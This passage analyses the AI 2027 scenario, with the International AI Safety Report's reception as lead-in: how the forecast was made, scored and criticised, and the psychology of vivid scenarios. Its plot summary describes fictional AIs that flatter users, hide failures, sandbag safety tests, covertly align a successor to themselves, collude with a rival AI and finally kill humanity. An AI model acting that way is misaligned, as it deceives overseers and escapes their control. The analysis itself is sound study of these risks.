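The UK and Australian governments have publicized the report. The UK government promoted the 2025 edition as "the global handbook on AI safety". National panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page that lists them. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarizes the second edition and names the Australians who contributed. None of this links the report to a particular law or budget. Such a link would be hard to find because officials who read the report would also have read newspapers, which could have influenced them too.

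Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, told an audience that the report's first edition was meant to inform discussion at the Paris summit of February 2025, and that "As we saw, that didn't happen!" He doesn't explain why in his slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. The reason may have been the report's caution, its length or a change in political mood.

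Journalists drew firmer conclusions than the writers had. heise online's German article *AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing safety practices were insufficient. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, a Canadian article, kept more of the uncertainty and quoted a line about how hard progress is to predict. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the sustainable-development institute IISD, said the writers had recommended several layers of safeguards. The mistake is understandable, because a heading in the executive summary says that layering multiple approaches "offers more robust risk management", and anyone who wants to cut risk will take that as advice. The third premise therefore holds in a weak sense. Other people do draw conclusions, but the writers can't control which ones.

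The main criticism of the report's caution is that it makes the report easy to ignore. The same paragraph warns against both waiting and acting too early, so governments can quote it whether or not they want to regulate. Bengio's UN panel was blunter in July 2026, warning that governments may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If that is right, even a good summary of established evidence will tend to reach governments late.

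Defenders of the rule can answer that explicit demands are easy to ignore too. The pause letter made a precise demand, and no leading company paused. A list of recommendations would also have given every company and ministry something to lobby against during drafting, and officials who disliked the proposals could have used them as an excuse to dismiss the evidence. This is a strong argument for keeping recommendations out of this report, but a weaker one for experts never making any.

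Bengio makes recommendations elsewhere. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that "Nobody has a crystal ball" and that governments should invest in understanding what may be coming and in avoiding the catastrophic cases. On 23 September 2026, two days after the UN panel released its measured brief, he spoke to the Security Council in his own name. In the text on his website, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls uncontrolled AI "an unprecedented threat" and says that the companies building the most powerful systems offer no convincing technical solutions. Pielke objects much less to open advocacy like this than to stealth advocacy. It lets the reports stay neutral while their chair campaigns, but it also gives people who dislike his speeches a reason to discount the reports. The experiment with the Facebook posts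 is mildly reassuring, since one scientist's advocacy did not reduce trust in his colleagues, although that scientist, unlike Bengio, had not chaired his colleagues' report.

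## AI 2027: a month-by-month story offered as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month, and in one of its two endings superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Yoshua Bengio recommends the scenario on its website, although his own reports for governments give no date for a catastrophe and no account of how one would unfold. He writes that nobody has a crystal ball, but that this type of content can help people notice important questions.

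### The scenario that came first

Daniel Kokotajlo had already written a year-by-year forecast of AI on his own. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, covered the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that he got many things wrong, but that he correctly predicted models that reason step by step in writing, companies spending more computing power on each answer, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writes that anyone who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

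OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later. While he worked there, he could say little in public about the future, and the sequel he had promised about 2027 and beyond did not appear. After leaving in 2024, he founded a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write it. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on it with him. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND. Larsen had done AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Alexander rewrote the text, and the others say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

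One good forecast is weak evidence of skill, since many people on LessWrong were guessing about AI in 2021 and readers remember the guess that came closest. According to an AI Futures Project blog post about reactions to AI 2027, the researcher Jan Kulveit has bet that the scenario will turn out less accurate than its 2021 predecessor. He wins $100 if he is right as of April 2028 and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet is only worth taking for someone who is at least about 89% sure.

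### Asking what would happen next

The team wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached the end. They threw the story away and started again many times, until they had a version they found plausible. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play the parts of companies, governments and AI systems. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of AI policy specialists and dozens of technical specialists.

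They also published five research supplements, which cover computing power, when advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might progress after that, what goals AI systems might have, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complains that many people missed these supplements, which he thinks turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

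In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most probable option for the big questions, such as timing, whether the AI is misaligned, and how far the government gets involved. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. For example, the story needs an AI with particular goals, and Lifland recalls giving the goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. It is therefore fairer to judge the forecast by its broad claims than by its details.

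The two endings should also be read differently. The authors say they wrote the first, in which humanity loses, with no destination in mind. They wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* says the second was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good result from a rather difficult situation. The hopeful ending is therefore closer to an answer to "how could this go well?" than to a forecast.

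### The plot up to October 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its competitors. In 2025 its AI agents can order a takeaway or edit code, but not reliably. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 helps it make progress on algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. In mid-2026, China's leaders become alarmed and begin to merge the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. By the end of the year, newly trained programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

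In 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and keeps it secret, but Chinese spies steal it in February. In March the company builds Agent-3, which codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Agent-3 reasons in "neuralese" instead of English, using streams of numbers that carry more information than words but that people cannot read. It flatters users and covers up its failures. After further training, the staff see fewer lies, but they can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

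By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The company relies on it to make the next model safe, but Agent-4 secretly works to make that model loyal to itself. The older Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting a deliberate effort to do the tasks badly. The findings reach the human safety researchers, who write a memo about their concern. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

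### Race and slowdown

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is charming and extremely useful, and within months most senior officials in Washington depend on its advice. The economy booms, and people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. By 2028 the safety researchers who predicted disaster are widely mocked. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart frighten their governments into an arms race, then arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two AIs, under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of more factories, the new AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

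In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. Staff cut the connections between the copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut it down and build models that have to reason in readable English, which makes them much less capable. The first speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The president merges most of the country's computing power into OpenBrain so that America keeps its lead, and the researchers eventually produce a superintelligence that does what it is told. Poverty and most diseases disappear, but a tiny group of people control the AI, and by 2030 they dominate a world government. AI 2027 includes reminders that this ending is not a recommendation.

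Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 would let people cut it off without resisting, since it could presumably predict the decision. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might decide without its knowledge. He added that people could, and probably should, treat Dai's point as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending, in which humanity survives.

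### The most likely year and the median year

The year 2027 was roughly the authors' modal year for superhuman AI, the single most likely one, but most of them thought it would probably come later. Both can be true because the later years can add up to more than half the probability even if each is less likely than 2027. Many people took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

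| Year superhuman AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 8% | 61% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 19% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Somebody with these beliefs could honestly put 2027 in a title while giving a 72% chance that superhuman AI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The distribution is right-skewed because superhuman AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades after 2027.

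The team gave an example of why a story made of likely events tends to show AI developing too quickly. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and each would delay AI. A writer who always chooses the more likely option leaves out all three. But if the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66% (1 minus 0.7 cubed).

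The authors' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024, and had moved to 2028 by publication. They explained this in a footnote until November 2025, when they moved the explanation to the foreword.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that it had been confident about 2027. Naming the scenario after a year made that misreading predictable. Several newspapers also exaggerated the change in the forecast by comparing the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, to December 2030. That is still a substantial delay, and the team admits that it had not reported its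 medians very prominently.

### A million visitors and one vice president

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Millions more watched a video version on YouTube by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In their introduction to an interview about the team's sequel, AI 2040, Rodriguez and Cox say that millions have read the original, including Vice President JD Vance.

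Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In AI 2027, that argument leads to human extinction, so reading the story does not seem to have settled the matter for him.

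No public evidence connects AI 2027 with a particular law, order or budget. Historians can date each step from Reagan's viewing of WarGames to his directive on computer security, but nobody has published a comparable timeline for AI 2027. The scenario may have changed how some officials think about AI without any document recording it, but visitor numbers and one reader in the White House show only that it got attention.

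### "A work of fiction, not a work of science"

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, gave this verdict, and Emily Bender called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction". Both remarks appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an assessment by MIT Technology Review.

AI 2027 contains fiction, since OpenBrain does not exist and nobody can know how a committee will vote in October 2027. But unlike most fiction, it also makes numerical predictions that could prove wrong within months, including scores on named tests, company revenues and spending on data centres. The authors invited sceptics to bet against them, and Diego Basch bet $100 that AI will not reach their standard for a superhuman coder by the end of 2028.

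Marcus's remark is more persuasive if it refers to the later chapters. AI 2027 itself says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and those trends are not much help in predicting what follows. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, though AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

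### A curve that reaches the sky from anywhere

Critics with a mathematical background attacked the model behind the dates. One version of the model starts from the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. This length has been doubling every few months, and the team thought the doublings might get faster. Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, objected that the assumed speed-up was so strong that the starting point hardly mattered, and that under the model even "a sloth with an abacus" would become superhuman within a few years.

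A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Even an infinite number of doublings then takes only 50 months (5 divided by 0.1). If a system needs eleven doublings to become a superhuman coder, it gets there in about 34 months. A system a million times worse needs twenty more doublings but gets there in 48 months, only 14 months later. At a constant five months per doubling, those twenty extra doublings would take more than eight years.

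The team conceded that it had added the accelerating trend to the model in a "quick-and-dirty way" that does not work for arbitrary starting points, and that it should have made clearer how much depended on that trend. But it defended the acceleration as a real possibility for current systems. It also said it had relied more on a second method, which estimates how long AI will take to master a research benchmark and then to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work. The blogger titotal found further problems, and the team agreed that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical run of the model. Lifland had never fully trusted the models. Their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028, while his own was 2030.

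The entrepreneur Steve Newman questioned the forecast for what happens after that point. The team estimated that people working without AI's help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AI would do it in about a year. Newman took this to require a speed-up of about 250 times and pointed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made 95% of research instantaneous but the other 5% took as long as ever, research would go only 20 times faster. A speed-up of 250 times would require the part that AI can't speed up to be less than 0.4% of the work.

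Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply the team endorsed, answered that by this stage of the story AI is better than the best people at every part of research, so no tasks are left that only people can do. He accepted that experiments would still need computing power and that this could matter a great deal, but thought that much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same computing power go over a hundred times further. This is a reasonable reply to Newman's argument about tasks, but it replaces a doubtful assumption about labour with one about judgement that is also doubtful. Events in 2025 and 2026 can't test it, because no AI yet outperforms the best researchers at all of their work.

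### Forecast or campaign?

Critics also complain that AI 2027 is advocacy presented as a prediction. The complaint has some basis. The team writes that it hopes to help steer towards "positive futures", and Larsen had run an advocacy group. Alexander hopes that when real researchers consider letting AI reason in neuralese, they will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. A few weeks after publication, the team was already considering policy recommendations.

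The authors deny the charge in the footnotes. They write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making a prophecy come true, but that they "emphatically are not doing this", since they hope that none of the scenario happens and their goal is accuracy.

A person can sincerely predict a disaster and also want to prevent it, as doctors do when they tell a patient to stop smoking. Kokotajlo and colleagues are open about what they fear, so they are hardly stealth advocates in Roger Pielke's sense. A better test for exaggeration is whether their mistakes all lean towards alarm. Most of their numbers for 2025 did turn out too high, which could reflect either exaggeration or honest error. But they published those misses themselves and moved their dates back when the evidence changed, and a campaigner trying to frighten people would have had good reasons to avoid doing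 either.

### Forecasts that change the future

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people believe it. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong partly because people believe it, as when a warning about an epidemic persuades enough people to get vaccinated to prevent it. Critics of AI 2027 worry about two self-fulfilling effects.

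One risk is that AI 2027 speeds up the race with China. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, argued soon after publication that the scenario was raising the chance of the outcome its authors feared, because it made frightening events look unavoidable and buried both its assumptions and the points where people could intervene. An official who reads that a lead of a few months could decide who controls the future may conclude that America must not slow down. Alexander draws some lessons of this kind himself. He expects that once AI masters cyberwarfare, fear of China's automated hackers will make it harder to win support for a pause. He also thinks that a country about to lose the race might consider attacking its rival's data centres.

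The race ending counts against Huang's point, because everyone dies even though America wins. The competition also existed before AI 2027 described it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, within five years. But the slowdown ending partly supports Huang, because America still keeps its lead and comes to dominate the world. Vance's answer to Douthat shows that a reader can finish the story and still worry mainly about China, though Vance may well have thought so before. Nobody has measured whether the scenario made officials more or less willing to slow down.

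The other worry is that stories about treacherous AI might make AI models more treacherous. Companies train language models on text from the internet, which now includes AI 2027 and commentary on it, and the models may learn from this text how an AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns models into helpful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

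So the worry has some experimental support, at least for models much smaller than the leading ones. It is still a weak reason not to publish AI 2027, because one scenario is a tiny part of the text that models train on, which already includes decades of stories about killer robots. The result also suggests that companies could add stories about well-behaved AI to their training data, which would be a better remedy than asking people to stop writing warnings.

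A scenario is hard to score if publishing it can prevent what it predicts. If AI 2027 persuaded companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and this prevented the disaster, the forecast would be wrong even though the warning had succeeded. This matters less for the early chapters, because a story on a website is unlikely to have had much effect on test scores or revenues in 2025.

### Keeping score

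*Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 LessWrong post by a sympathetic outsider, was the first detailed check of the forecast. It compared the predictions for mid-2025 with the best results at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The best model scored 62% at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, they had predicted 85%, and the best score was 82%. The post concluded that the predictions were accurate but a few weeks late.

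Commenters were less impressed because the scenario had come out in April, only about four months before the August it forecast. Being a month or more late over that period meant that progress was 25% to 33% slower than predicted. At that rate, events two years away would take up to eight months longer. One commenter also pointed out that the 82% came from making many attempts at each problem and picking the best, and that the OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the test.

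In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded themselves more strictly than their admirer had. They divided actual progress by predicted progress, so 100% means exactly on pace, and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed overall. Counting each prediction separately would have given an average of 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, so they chose to give each category equal weight. The table shows some of their results.

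| What they predicted for 2025 | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The prediction in the first row missed badly. The best score was already 72% when AI 2027 made the prediction, and it rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. For the length of coding tasks, the forecast's accuracy depends on what progress is compared with. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecast's model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph that had been circulated, which contained an error.

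Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the figure had risen to about 75% by July 2026. Newsroom America reports that the consultant Johannes Haus, who has divided the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, independently put progress at about 70% until late in the year. Kokotajlo told MIT Technology Review that the scenario "feels roughly on track", with core capabilities ahead of schedule. He also said that AI may already be better at hacking than he and his colleagues had projected.

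The team's forecasts followed a similar course, moving later throughout 2025 and then earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update that year moved the dates slightly earlier still. Critics were premature in treating the delays of 2025 as proof that the team was backing away from its forecast, although even the new dates are later than the one in the story, where coding is fully automated by March 2027.

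One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a score of 65% or 75% is weak evidence of who has the better view of 2027, because even a hardened sceptic would have made much the same predictions for 2025. Comparing the score with other forecasters' results helps somewhat. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, 88% by December against an actual 81%, but their forecast of AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the true figure. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) examined 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, and only company leaders had mostly been slightly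 too optimistic. Like those leaders, Kokotajlo and colleagues overestimated the pace of progress in a period when nearly everyone else underestimated it.

### Machines are easier to predict than governments

MIT Technology Review found that AI 2027 had been largely right about the leading companies' revenue, AI's electricity use, data centre spending, and AI's coding and hacking ability, but badly wrong in its social, economic and regulatory forecasts. The team that wrote it agrees with some of this assessment. In the story, China's leaders begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, but the team has since conceded that nothing like this seems to have happened.

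AI 2027's biggest error, in its authors' view, was its forecast of public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Just after publication, the authors predicted that 4% would name AI in 2027, and in the story the figure reaches 20% after the whistleblower's leak. They later reported that the poll had shown no progress by 2026, although they suspect they chose a poor measure, because people now seem to talk about AI far more. Answers to the Gallup question are hard to shift. For example, only 1% named climate change at the time of the prediction. Even so, the authors wrote the story partly to get the public's attention and had expected more of it by now.

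A simple explanation for the difference is that computing power, revenue and test scores had been rising along fairly steady curves for years, and AI 2027 extended them. It had no such curve for how a president or a politburo reacts to a new technology. This suggests that the most doubtful parts of the remaining story are those that depend on people's decisions. The extinction and survival endings both begin in the same month, with the same AI and the same evidence against it, and they diverge only because two members of a ten-person committee vote differently.

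## Whether a detailed story improves or distorts judgement

Readers of AI 2027 in April 2025 had to judge how much of it to believe long before events could test it. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and have found that a vivid, detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. This raises a concern about AI 2027, because its team rewrote the forecast several times to make it more engaging. Scenario writers reply that vague warnings have their own faults, some of which are worse.

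### "How exactly?"

People who hear for the first time that superintelligence could kill everyone tend to ask exactly how it would. Believers often answer with a comparison to chess. An amateur who plays Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can be sure of losing without knowing how, since anyone who could predict Carlsen's moves would be about as good as him.

The chess comparison shows that a prediction can be sound without saying how the outcome will happen. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI system would start without factories, laboratories or soldiers. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces at the start will lose to an ordinary club player. To judge whether humanity's head start is big enough, people have to look at particular routes to catastrophe, how long each would take and who might notice.

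Officials also need to know about specific ways AI could cause harm. A health minister who hears only that AI might find some way to kill people can do little except support or oppose AI in general. A minister who hears a story in which an AI system orders genetic material for a virus from a commercial supplier can require suppliers to check their customers. That would leave other routes open, and an AI system much cleverer than people would presumably look for them.

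Writing a story also makes it harder to skip steps, which the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues often did. An author who writes a scene in which an escaped model copies itself to rented servers has to explain how the model pays and how it gets past the identity checks. Exercises based on invented events can also expose real weaknesses. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals could not cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash.

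Critics can disagree with a story more precisely than with an abstract argument. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reply on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, goes through the scenario section by section. It agrees entirely with the account of mid-2025 but predicts slightly slower progress, worse information security and more rogue AI agents than Kokotajlo and colleagues do.

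Another defence is that a story is the easiest way to convey a forecaster's beliefs. A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a wide range of possible futures, which most people find hard to take in. The forecaster can instead describe one of those futures, much as someone might explain a climate by describing a single day. But a single story doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, just as a single day doesn't show how much the weather varies. AI 2027 also wasn't picked at random from the range of possible futures. It follows the option that seemed likeliest on each big question, and choosing this way tends to leave out delays.

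### The arithmetic of added detail

Two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, so each event an author adds to a forecast makes it less likely or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged.

A reader who considers a ten-step story one step at a time may find every step convincing and so believe the whole story. But if each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening. The table shows how quickly the chance falls with each added step.

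| Chance of each step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

Small disagreements about how likely each step is can lead to a large disagreement about the whole story. If an author thinks each step of a ten-step story is 90% likely and a critic thinks each is 70% likely, both expect each step to happen, but the author gives the full story a 35% chance and the critic gives it about 3%.

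Multiplying the steps gives good reason to doubt a particular story, but critics can misuse this arithmetic to dismiss the catastrophe at the end. The 11% applies only to that exact sequence of events, and the catastrophe could come about in other ways. Suppose that when events depart from the story, AI still causes the catastrophe 30% of the time. The total chance of catastrophe is then 11% plus 30% of the remaining 89%, or about 38%.

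### Russia invades Poland

Professional forecasters also get this wrong. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen.

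The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The suspension occurs whenever both events occur, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In a similar experiment, students thought a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood was more likely (3.1%) than a deadly flood anywhere in North America (2.2%).

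Some of this has an innocent explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, and it is sensible to raise an estimate after learning of a new way for something to happen. If that were the whole explanation, the detailed scenario would have corrected an oversight.

But people make the same mistake when they see both versions together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second. When the researchers asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of another, only 29% made the corresponding mistake. A causal link between the two details seems to make the combination more convincing.

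Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", the figure rose to 50%. AI scenarios depend heavily on motives and causes. In AI 2027, for example, Agent-4 betrays OpenBrain because it wants its successor to be loyal to itself. This motive makes the betrayal easier to believe, but a betrayal for that particular reason must be less likely than a betrayal for any reason at all.

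Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because people give too much weight to the series of likely steps by which a plan could succeed, and too little to the many individually unlikely ways it could fail.

### Picturing the future

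Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people aren't asked to explain it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result too made no difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses.

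Later researchers found similar effects for winning a contest and being arrested, according to *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012). Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it when they got the chance. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. As the chapter's title suggests, imagining an event can also have the opposite effect, since people may think it less likely if they struggle to picture it. A scenario in which an AI steals a password could therefore persuade more people than one in which it builds microscopic machines, regardless of which is more likely.

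Repeatedly imagining an emotional event can also make it seem more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine future encounters with people they knew, then imagine half of those encounters several more times. The students rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating for unpleasant events from 2.27 to 2.77 and for pleasant ones from 2.47 to 2.81, but the small rise for neutral events was not significant. After repetition, the students found all three kinds about equally plausible.

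These experiments differ quite a bit from reading a long scenario about technology. Participants made up or pictured short events, often about their own lives, and a plausibility rating is not a probability. Still, AI 2027 is emotional and easy to picture, and its readers encountered it again in podcasts and videos. At least some of this probably affected how likely they thought the scenario was.

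Montgomery and Nelson worry more about fear, which can lead officials to treat a possible disaster as a probable one. Their example is the "one percent doctrine" that American officials applied to Iraq, under which they had to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. Huw Price's rule that a small chance of extinction deserves serious study does not require anyone to act as though extinction were certain, but a frightened minister might confuse it with the one percent doctrine.

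### When experts think of too many possibilities

Open-minded experts are especially prone to being misled by detailed scenarios. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring political forecasts, tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. He had experts work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan in a blog post for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the various outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but in the Canadian case they added up to 158% on average afterwards.

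Tetlock's explanation is that experts divided a vague possibility, the break-up of Canada, into specific stories, such as Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta seeking closer ties with the United States. Each story seemed plausible on its own, and the others became hard to keep in mind. An expert could bring the total back to 100% by shrinking every estimate in proportion, so that 40% became about 25%. But this would not correct the distortion if some estimates had risen more than others. The exercise had raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen.

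Specialists in the topic who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, were the worst affected. Foxes are usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs benefited from dismissing odd possibilities. This gives some support to people who refuse to take AI scenarios seriously, but the support is limited because Canada did not break up, and dismissing odd possibilities improves forecasts only when those possibilities don't happen.

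Tetlock still used scenarios in a later forecasting tournament. Some participants learned to develop scenarios and make the scenarios' probabilities add up to 100%, while others learned probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that people can be trained out of their biases, and calls this programme a rare exception.

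Authors could also put a probability beside the story, but readers differ in how much they use it. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) gave members of the public forecasts of events such as terrorist attacks, with a stated likelihood and, in some cases, a supporting narrative. When there was a narrative, people who were good with numbers relied more on the stated likelihood, and those who were less so relied more on the narrative. People made better use of the likelihood when it was a percentage than when it was a frequency or a verbal phrase. A probability in a footnote will therefore be least useful to people who are less good with numbers, although they are the most likely to be swayed by the story.

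Listing the causes of an event usually makes it seem more likely, but Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that giving each cause its own probability makes the event seem less likely. In their first experiment, 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could cause it, and others saw the list with a probability for each, such as 8%. Seeing these small probabilities lowered people's sense of the overall risk, even though they had all read the 58% figure.

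The fleas are alternative causes, but the steps of a story all have to happen, so this doesn't show how people would react to a percentage beside every chapter. It is more relevant when an expert lists five separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 2% chance. Readers may remember that each one was improbable and forget that together they come to about 10%.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

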